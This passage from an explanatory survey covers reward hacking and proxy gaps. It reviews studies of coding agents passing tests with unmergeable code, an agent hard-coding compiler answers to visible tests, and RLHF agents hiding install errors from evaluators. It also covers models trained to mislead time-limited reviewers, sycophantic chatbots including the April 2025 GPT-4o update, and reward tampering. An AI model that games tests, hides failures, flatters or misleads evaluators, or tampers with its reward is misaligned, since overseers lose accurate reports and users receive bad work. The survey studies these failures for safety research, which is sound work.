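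Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other quality problems, such as brittle or verbose code. One of the four didn't implement the core function correctly, an error the tests should have caught. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four fit to merge, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole task.

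The second comparison was larger and used better-qualified judges. METR (2026) paid four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The changes were attempts at 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code with tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Because the baseline comes from only 47 changes,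 it could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the original problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its changes were rejected for code quality alone.

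METR warns against reading this as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise after comments, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. But the comparison also favored the agents in one way, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

Neither study shows optimisation widening the gap. The agents in the first never saw the tests they had to pass, so they couldn't tailor their code to them. In the second, test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates. That difference fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that were state of the art when released. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. METR suggests that training on automatically graded tasks may have made models better at what tests can check, but neither study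 tested this.

Little of what the maintainers objected to was hidden, but finding it took an expert's time.

### Which qualities the tests miss

Some of these qualities don't affect what the program does today, so no test of its present behaviour could detect them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers wrote the benchmark's tasks and grading criteria. One task was to route every warning message in a program through a single new function. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, but if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line would move.

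Besides correct behaviour, FrontierCode checks that a change does no damage elsewhere, passes the project's build and style checks, includes meaningful tests, touches only what it needs to, and is readable and well designed. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. That score doesn't measure the gap, because code that doesn't work also lowers it. It is also dated, since Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard now shows version 2.0 of the benchmark.

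Even this list is coarse. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Bavota (2026) examined 914 software changes whose descriptions attributed a problem to AI-generated code, and 299 conversations between developers and AI tools. After discarding false matches and interviewing 20 practitioners and researchers, he identified 87 types of quality issue.

A customer may not mention security at all. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six leading models 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, with separate tests for function and security. The models passed between 73.6% and 91.3% of the functional tests, but the best model passed both kinds of test on only 25.1% of tasks. At least about two-thirds of that model's working solutions were therefore insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) similarly found exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70% of the working code that agents wrote.

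These benchmarks use tasks in which security is easy to get wrong, and ordinary work looks less alarming. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared changes that agents and people had submitted to real projects and found no class of vulnerability that was more common in the agents' code overall. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of the agents' changes and 2.2% of the humans'. The benchmarks are still evidence about the cause. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, models almost never secured code when the weakness depended on an unstated policy. The problem there was that the person setting the task hadn't written the policy down, not that it was hard to measure.

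### Is a maintainer's approval the true goal?

Acceptance by a maintainer is also a proxy. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes by coding agents that were supposed to make programs faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the promised improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Of 28 sets of tests submitted with the changes, 17 also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the change had helped. FrontierCode checks for this problem by running an agent's tests on the unrepaired program, where they should fail.

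Maintainers can be lenient about other things too. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) studied agents' attempts to reorganise code without changing what it does. Maintainers merged 73.5% of them, including many that introduced problems a standard checking program could detect.

Reviewers may also be stricter with AI than with people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers to rate how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. When the change reorganised code, 146 gave a lower rating if an AI had written it, and 21 gave a higher one. METR's maintainers didn't know who had written each change, so this prejudice is a less likely explanation of the 24 points.

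Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects may be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change and not every valid solution. METR showed its maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. Correcting for overly strict tests would therefore do little to narrow the gap it measured.

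### When the agent can see the tests

If an agent can run the tests and keep revising until it passes, the tests become its target. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied this with 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. A second set, which the agent never saw, used the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test did both in one query. The gap is

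Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap varied widely. The largest gap was 21 percentage points in programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 in programs of over 25,000 lines. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small programs were hard too.

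In the most extreme case described in detail, the agent's task was to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a machine can run. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for every visible test and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the attempts kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

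This is direct evidence of optimisation widening the gap, since selection on the proxy reduced the held-out score from 43% to 0%. Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare, but the agent more often built each feature separately and the pieces didn't fit together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count all such gaps as reward hacking. But tests that combine features are also harder, and an agent that had never seen the visible tests might also do worse on the combined ones. One would have to run such an agent to know how much of the gap comes from aiming at the visible tests.

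The evidence from longer searches is mixed. The gap didn't disappear with more attempts, and for some agents and search methods it grew, particularly in the worst runs.

The specification says that users will combine the features, so the held-out quantity was known in advance, and measuring it only required writing more tests. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but richer tests increased the compiler's gap by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that better tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked the signal, and may backfire when the work is too hard.

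Stronger models had smaller gaps, whereas in the traffic experiments larger networks did more harm. The two studies measured capability differently. Pan and colleagues trained each network from scratch on the proxy, so a more capable agent was one that was better at raising the proxy. Zhao and colleagues compared finished language models by their scores on a test of general knowledge. All of these models could pass the visible tests, and the stronger ones were better at building the whole program. They had also learned a lot about software before seeing the task, so the tests weren't their only guide to what the user wanted. A strong model could therefore have a small gap that grows with further training on the same tests.

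### A hospital risk score

The best-known case from public life is a risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software is a prediction system rather than a reinforcement learner, but its designers also had to use a proxy for a goal they couldn't measure directly.

The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The software instead predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year, which is easy to look up afterwards in insurance claims. Predicting cost looked sensible because sick people cost more on average.

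*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the score with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

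The difference arose because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Barriers to getting treatment and unequal treatment by doctors can both produce such a difference. The software recorded the lower spending as lower need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

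They then trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The software's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. A new score that combined predicted cost with predicted health reduced the bias by 84%, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score.

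The hospital's records already included chronic conditions, so a better target was available. Even those records only partly capture the need for care, since patients who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the study as an example of the real-world harm of reward hacking, but that stretches the term, because no agent was looking for ways to raise a score. Cost was a poor measure of need, as even a perfect forecast of it would have led the hospital to overlook the same patients, and the study doesn't show that optimisation made the measure worse.

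New York State's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, soon after the study appeared. In 2021 Obermeyer and several colleagues published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such scores. Its method is to write down what each algorithm should ideally predict and what it actually predicts, then check whether people from different groups with the same score are equally well off by the ideal measure.

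## What changes when a person who sees only part gives the feedback?

When the person giving feedback sees only part of what happens, training favours behaviour that looks good to them, whether or not it is good. Asking people to judge behaviour means the designer doesn't have to write a reward function, and it avoids some mistakes, such as scoring a boat race by the number of targets hit. But people judge from a video, a log or a few minutes' reading, and an agent can win their approval by changing what they see.

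### Learning a reward from comparisons

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person picks which of two short clips of the agent comes closer to the goal, a program updates the reward function it has inferred, and the agent trains on that reward before the person sees new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but the robot trained on it did a much less elegant backflip.

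To turn choices into rewards, the program needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose the better option more often, but not always, and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. If two runs of the agent, s and s′, have returns G(s) and G(s′), the probability that the person prefers s is

P(s over s′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(s) − G(s′)))).

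The number β measures how reliably the person prefers the better run. With β at 1, the person prefers a run whose return is higher by 1 about 73% of the time, and one whose return is higher by 3 about 95% of the time. The program infers the difference in return from how often the person prefers one run to another, so 73% implies a difference of 1. With unlimited comparisons, it can recover the return of every run, except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which policy is best. This guarantee holds only if the person sees everything that matters in each run.

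### The grasping claw

In one task from the same project, a simulated robot had to grasp an object with its claw. The evaluators watched on a screen and, as Dharna and colleagues point out, saw the scene from only one angle. The robot learned to hold its claw in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from that angle.

The result resembles the cleaning robot that covers a mess, but here nobody had written a reward for what the camera showed. The evaluators wanted a real grasp and chose the clips that seemed to show one. The program then inferred a reward that was high for anything that looked like a grasp.

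The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to judge depth. OpenAI says this solved this particular problem. The fix changed what the evaluators could see but not the learning method. It was simple because someone had noticed the trick and the evaluators were missing only one quantity, the distance between the claw and the object.

### What training infers from a partial view

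Lang and colleagues modeled this kind of failure mathematically, with an agent that observes the full state and an evaluator who observes only part of it.

1. The agent produces a run s, which is a sequence of states.
2. The evaluator receives only the observations O(s), and several runs may produce the same ones.
3. From these observations o, the evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that the run was really s′.
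4. The evaluator values the observations at the average return under that belief, Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′), where the sum is over all possible runs.
5. When comparing two runs, the evaluator follows the Boltzmann formula, but with these averages in place of the true returns.
6. The RLHF program treats the choices as if the evaluator had seen both runs in full. It therefore assigns to each run the return G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), again apart from a constant.
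7. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average of G_obs, called J_obs, instead of the highest average true return, J.

In effect, the agent earns reward for the evaluator's belief that things went well. Rewarding belief was harmless for the mopping robot as long as the designer had the sensor model right, and something similar holds here. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows exactly which policy the agent follows and updates beliefs perfectly. Such an evaluator would be right on average even without looking, because they could calculate how well the policy does.

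Real evaluators don't know the agent's policy. In the model, their beliefs also stay the same while the agent changes, so the agent can learn to produce logs or images that the evaluators trust too much.

The problem doesn't depend on having a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains a language model directly on people's choices. Those choices already reflect the false impression, and Lang and colleagues show that their argument covers this method too.

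### Hiding an error, or proving there was none

In the software-installation example, the agent has already installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for running general programs on a graphics card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. As before, the agent can hide a failure by redirecting the error message. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, which is 1 in the calculations below. A run is therefore worth 11 if the installation succeeds, −4 if it visibly fails, −5 if it fails and the agent hides it, and 1 if the agent stops after the driver.

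The evaluator reads only the log. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped or it hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, such a log looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 of a log with an error in it. With β at 1, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time, compared with 27% for someone who knew what had happened.

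The table gives the average value of three policies in two cases. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log conceals a failure. In the second, the installation succeeds 10% of the time and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| After the driver, the agent | Case 1: true value (J) | Case 1: value inferred (J_obs) | Case 2: true value (J) | Case 2: value inferred (J_obs) |
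|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training teaches the agent to hide errors. This happens whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), or about 83%. Even an evaluator who thinks most silent logs conceal a failure would therefore reinforce hiding. A larger penalty for hiding lowers the threshold, because the evaluator then scores a silent log lower for the same suspicion.

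In the second case, the agent should stop because the installation will probably fail. But the evaluator is so suspicious that they mistake stopping for a concealed failure. Training therefore favours attempting the installation in full view, which loses 3.5 in reward and only shows the evaluator that the agent is hiding nothing.

Stopping is the best policy whenever the chance of success is below one third, but training would not lead to it, however trusting or suspicious the person giving feedback is. An agent that tries and hides its errors produces either the same log as one that stopped or a log that reports a success. So as long as success is possible, the agent that hides its errors looks better on average than one that stops.

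### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The two cases illustrate the two failures that Lang and colleagues define. The difference between G_obs and a run's true return is an overestimation error if G_obs is higher and an underestimation error if it is lower. Averaging each error over a policy's runs gives two numbers for the policy.

- A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. In the first case, hiding errors has an average overestimation error of 1.5, while showing them has none.
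- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true value, J. In the second case, stopping has an average underestimation error of 5.4. Trying in full view removes that error, but the true value falls from 1 to −2.5.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because we usually want agents to keep people informed. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on past work, the supervisor is better informed but the research suffers.

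Another example shows how the same evidence can lead to either failure. An agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a mathematics library. A successful installation earns a reward of 5, and a failed one earns −1. The installer normally logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The agent can also have success confirmed in a long log, which lowers the reward by 1 because people dislike reading it. If the installation works half the time, the average reward is 2 for installing with the normal log, 1.5 for installing with the long log, and 0 for stopping.

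If evaluators are 90% sure that a silent log means success, stopping looks worth 4.5. The agent then learns to stop and get credit for a library it never installed. If they are only 10% sure, stopping looks worth 0.5, and the agent learns to produce the long log. Either way, the evaluators don't get the quiet installation they would want if they could see everything.

By the main theorem, at least one of these failures must appear whenever training leads to a worse policy. The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. It compares a truly best policy that doesn't maximise J_obs with a policy that maximises J_obs but isn't truly best. Relative to the first, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. To conclude that RLHF produces the second policy, we must also assume unlimited comparisons and evaluators who follow the Boltzmann formula.

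The theorem doesn't imply that partial observation always ruins training. In the first installation case, suspicion above 83% leads to the honest policy. An overestimate doesn't always indicate a bad policy either, since Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best available action looks better than it is.

"Deceptive" here describes an effect on the evaluator. Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and their formula uses only errors and scores. The agent doesn't have to understand that someone is watching or want to mislead them. The claw could have drifted in front of the object by chance. Evaluators preferred that clip, and training made the movement more common. Deliberately interfering with an evaluation would be a different, more specific fault.

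### How wrong the evaluator must be

A short calculation shows how much evaluators must misjudge for a worse policy to win. Let the evaluation error of a policy π be

Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

It is positive if the policy looks better than it is. Let π* be a truly best policy and π_obs the policy that training finds. Because π_obs maximises J_obs,

J_obs(π_obs) ≥ J_obs(π*).

Each side is the true value plus the evaluation error, so

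J(π_obs) + Δ(π_obs) ≥ J(π*) + Δ(π*).

Rearranging gives

Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs).

The right-hand side is the true value lost by choosing the worse policy, so that policy can win only if evaluation error favours it by at least that much. In the first installation case, hiding errors loses 0.5 in true value but gains 1.5 from evaluation error. In the second, the pointless attempt loses 3.5 and gains 5.4, entirely because the evaluator underrates stopping.

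This form of the result comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, who credit it to Lang and colleagues. The theorem about the two failures follows in one more step. A policy's evaluation error is its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error, so if evaluation error increases from one policy to another, either overestimation error has increased or underestimation error has decreased.

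The derivation applies to any proxy, including the camera reward, so we can't use it to estimate how often human evaluators go wrong or by how much. But it does show that if evaluators misjudge every policy by at most 0.5 in either direction, training to the optimum can't lose more than 1. The 0.5 limit has to hold for every policy because an evaluator may be accurate about the behaviour an agent shows at the start of training and badly wrong about what it finds later.

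Li and colleagues use the same quantity to decide how strongly to punish deception. They add a monitor that reads the whole run, and the agent loses reward for each deception that the monitor reports and a separate verifier confirms. If the verifier is perfect, their proof requires the average penalty to exceed what a deceptive policy gains from evaluation error. For the agent that hides errors, the penalty must average more than 1.5 per run. In this example, a little over 1 would be enough to make hiding errors earn less than showing them, since hiding raises J_obs by only 1.

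### Can the program correct for the missing view?

The program in this model makes an avoidable mistake by treating the evaluator as someone who saw everything. If it were given exactly what the evaluator saw and believed, it could look for a return function that explains the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this works in some tasks and can't work in others.

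It works in the NumPy example. A silent log may mean a quiet success or no attempt, so the program can learn only an average of the two values from the evaluator's choices. But it can calculate the value of stopping after Python from runs whose logs show clearly what happened. That value is the value of a run in which Python installs and NumPy visibly fails, plus the amount by which a failure lowers the return. The program finds this amount by comparing a run that does nothing with one that fails straight away. This works because the return is a sum of rewards for separate states, so a failure lowers it by the same amount in both places. Relative to stopping, the silent log looks worth 4.5 to an evaluator who is 90% sure that it means success. The program can divide 4.5 by 0.9 to recover the true value of success, 5.

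In the CUDA example, some information about the reward function can't be recovered from the evaluator's choices. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent redirected its error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks that half of these successes came with redirection. The evaluator would then make the same choices if either kind of success earned a reward of 10 as if success earned 0 with normal logging and 20 with redirection. Under the second reward function, the best policy is to redirect errors. No number of comparisons could rule out that reward function, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

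Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. In their notation, Γ turns a reward function into the returns of all runs, and the belief matrix **B** averages those returns into the values that evaluators assign to observations. The ambiguity, ker **B** ∩ im Γ, contains every change in returns that some reward function could produce (im Γ) and that leaves all those values unchanged (ker **B**). If it contains only zero, the evaluators' choices determine the true return apart from a constant. Otherwise, the program has to choose between reward functions that fit the choices equally well, and some of them may be dangerous. In one of the paper's constructed cases, a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to a worse policy than ignoring the problem and maximising J_obs.

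The researchers tested both examples with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew. They first trained agents with ordinary RLHF under many combinations of penalty and belief. In the CUDA example, the switch between hiding and showing errors came exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, the theory was right in all but four settings, where the agent used the long log instead of stopping.

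Lang and colleagues then compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four settings, and the corrected version chose the right one in three. In the first CUDA case, the corrected version still learned to hide errors. In the second, it learned to stop, which they attributed to luck because the ambiguity remained. These experiments are proofs of concept in worlds with only a few states, and the program received the evaluators' exact choice probabilities.

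### Known beliefs and noisy choices

The correction depends on knowing what evaluators believe. The CUDA example needs a table with five possible logs and eight possible runs. In a real task both numbers would be enormous, and different people would need different tables. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about the entire state of a complex system, so they suggest modelling what people expect about a few features that matter to them. Li and colleagues argue that beliefs a researcher specifies by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks in which agents act through free-form language.

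Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns, but the error in the beliefs may have to be very small. For example, a NumPy evaluator who is only 10% sure that a silent log means success would value that log at 0.5. A program that assumes the evaluator is 20% sure would divide 0.5 by 0.2 and value success at 2.5 instead of 5. The quiet installation would then seem worth 0.75, less than the 1.5 of the installation with the long log, and the agent would go back to producing logs that nobody wants.

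Boltzmann-rational choice is also a strong assumption. It implies that how often people pick the worse option reveals how much worse they think it is. Real mistakes may instead follow a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, and the program would treat that bias as a real difference in value. The formula for G_obs would then be wrong, although the inequality would still apply to whatever objective training maximises.

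Lang and colleagues regard their assumption as optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. Better choices by evaluators can't always help. Suppose an agent has three options. The best and a mediocre one look identical, but the best occasionally results in the third, which looks different. No strict preference between the two appearances leads to the best option. If evaluators prefer the shared appearance, training favours the mediocre option, because it produces that appearance every time. If they prefer the other, training favours the third option.

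The model also assumes that the evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the world, so it leaves out cases where an AI system tells people what it has done, as language models often do. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing.

### Evaluators in a hurry

A person with access to all the evidence can still miss things for lack of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. The evaluators had a model's answer, its argument and the source passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. Few people could read that much in three minutes. In a second task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could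 write tests and run it.

Wen and colleagues used 250 questions to compare each language model before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they trained one version using a reward model built on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another using general preferences that users had expressed on a public website for comparing chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

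RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved their answers more often.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
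| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, since the evaluators had only two answers to choose from. They put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

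The trained models' wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complex logic. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

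When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward was responsible, not RLHF's training procedure in general. But unlike the evaluator in the Lang model, the hurried evaluators in this experiment judged the finished models and did not supply the training feedback. One of the rewards for the reading task was based on judgements from people with no time limit. The models had learned to exploit an imperfect imitation of human judgement, and what they learned also misled people.

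The models had only about seven billion parameters and the evaluators all had similar skills, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had recognised flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but on the RLHF model it did little better than guessing. The RLHF model may have had no hidden intention to detect, or the detector may just have been measuring the wrong signal.

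### Ratings before the consequences

A customer may read all of a chatbot's advice about a purchase and still not know whether it was good, because that depends on what happens after they follow it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate ratings reward the chatbot for raising expectations. The customer rates the conversation by how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation.

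Researchers trained chatbots to give shopping advice, using feedback from simulated customers. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, while the customer had to ask. The true score was −1 if the customer bought a product that failed their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had that resolution, when none did.

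Liang and colleagues then changed only the timing of the feedback. After the simulated customer made a decision, another language model simulated the outcome, for example that the television lacked 8K resolution. The customer rated the conversation only after learning this. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. In the Lang model's terms, the evaluator's belief no longer depends only on what the chatbot says. The simulated outcome may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't improve it by talking persuasively, as long as the simulation doesn't treat the conversation as evidence about the product.

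In a study with 200 people, Liang and colleagues compared a chatbot trained on immediate feedback with one trained with hindsight. Immediate ratings were similar, averaging 3.74 out of 5 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The true scores were −0.16 and 0.43, so customers of the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the item, which 64% did with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

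This is direct evidence that the timing of feedback matters, at least when the outcome soon becomes clear. The simulator could check the product table to see whether a television had 8K resolution. The consequences of advice about a career or an illness are much harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more adaptive simulation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

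ChatGPT showed a similar weakness. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind it, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies. Users could see each whole reply, but when they rated it they often couldn't know whether the praise was deserved or how the advice would turn out. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much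 on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's account, which the company called an early assessment, is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

The account says more about why the tests missed the problem. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which replies they preferred and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it, but a model that had learned to win quick approval would probably do well on a test that measured it. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.

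Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, the company had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then said it would revise its feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and would block future releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

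## How does this differ from an agent manipulating its reward?

An agent with an inadequate reward function can score well while everything that computes its score works as the designer intended. The boat that circled in a lagoon, for example, changed neither the scoring program nor the record of its points. An agent that manipulates its reward changes the program, the stored score or the information the program receives. Researchers call this reward tampering or wireheading. The term wireheading comes from experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through electrodes and forgot to eat.

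### Two kinds of tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering by which part of the reward process the agent interferes with.

Reward-function tampering changes the program that calculates the reward, its output, or the feedback that program learns from. In a small grid game, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two special cells, which switch the rewards for a rock and for a diamond between −1 and +1. An ordinary learner gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and collecting everything.

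In input tampering, the agent leaves the reward function unchanged but feeds it misleading information. In another version of the game, the agent sees only four cells at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like taping pictures to a camera lens. After adding four, it goes to the goal area and earns the highest possible reward without moving any real diamonds.

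To work out when an agent could gain by tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams. A square stands for an action, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else that matters, such as the state of the office. A solid arrow from A to B means that A can affect B. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. For the cleaning robot, three chains matter:

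- Cleaning: action → messes in the office → camera image → reward
- Input tampering: action → what the camera can show → camera image → reward
- Reward-function tampering: action → reward program → reward

The agent can't gain that way if a chain is missing, but it may gain nothing even when the chain is there, because the diagram doesn't show how large the effects are. The diagram also can't expose the fault in the boat example, because the boat affects its score through the targets it hits, just as an honest racer does. The fault is in the number of points the program gives for those targets.

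Whether something counts as tampering also depends on what people assumed. In the grid game, the user assumes that the agent will neither step on the special cells nor walk around the user to avoid correction, so an agent that does either is tampering. A robot with a camera has to turn its head, which normally changes the image. Everitt and colleagues therefore speak of input tampering only when the agent changes the relationship between the world and the image beyond its intended range. To identify tampering, we need to know the states, actions and rewards, but also which part of the world is the reward process and how its owner expected it to work.

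### A definition without intentions

Skalse and colleagues avoid these questions by asking only whether two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In symbols, the functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two functions. How a policy gets its score doesn't matter. A proxy may prefer circling to racing, or an edited score to an earned one, and the definition covers both. It also doesn't matter what an agent wants or understands. The definition only compares two rankings, and no agent has to follow either policy.

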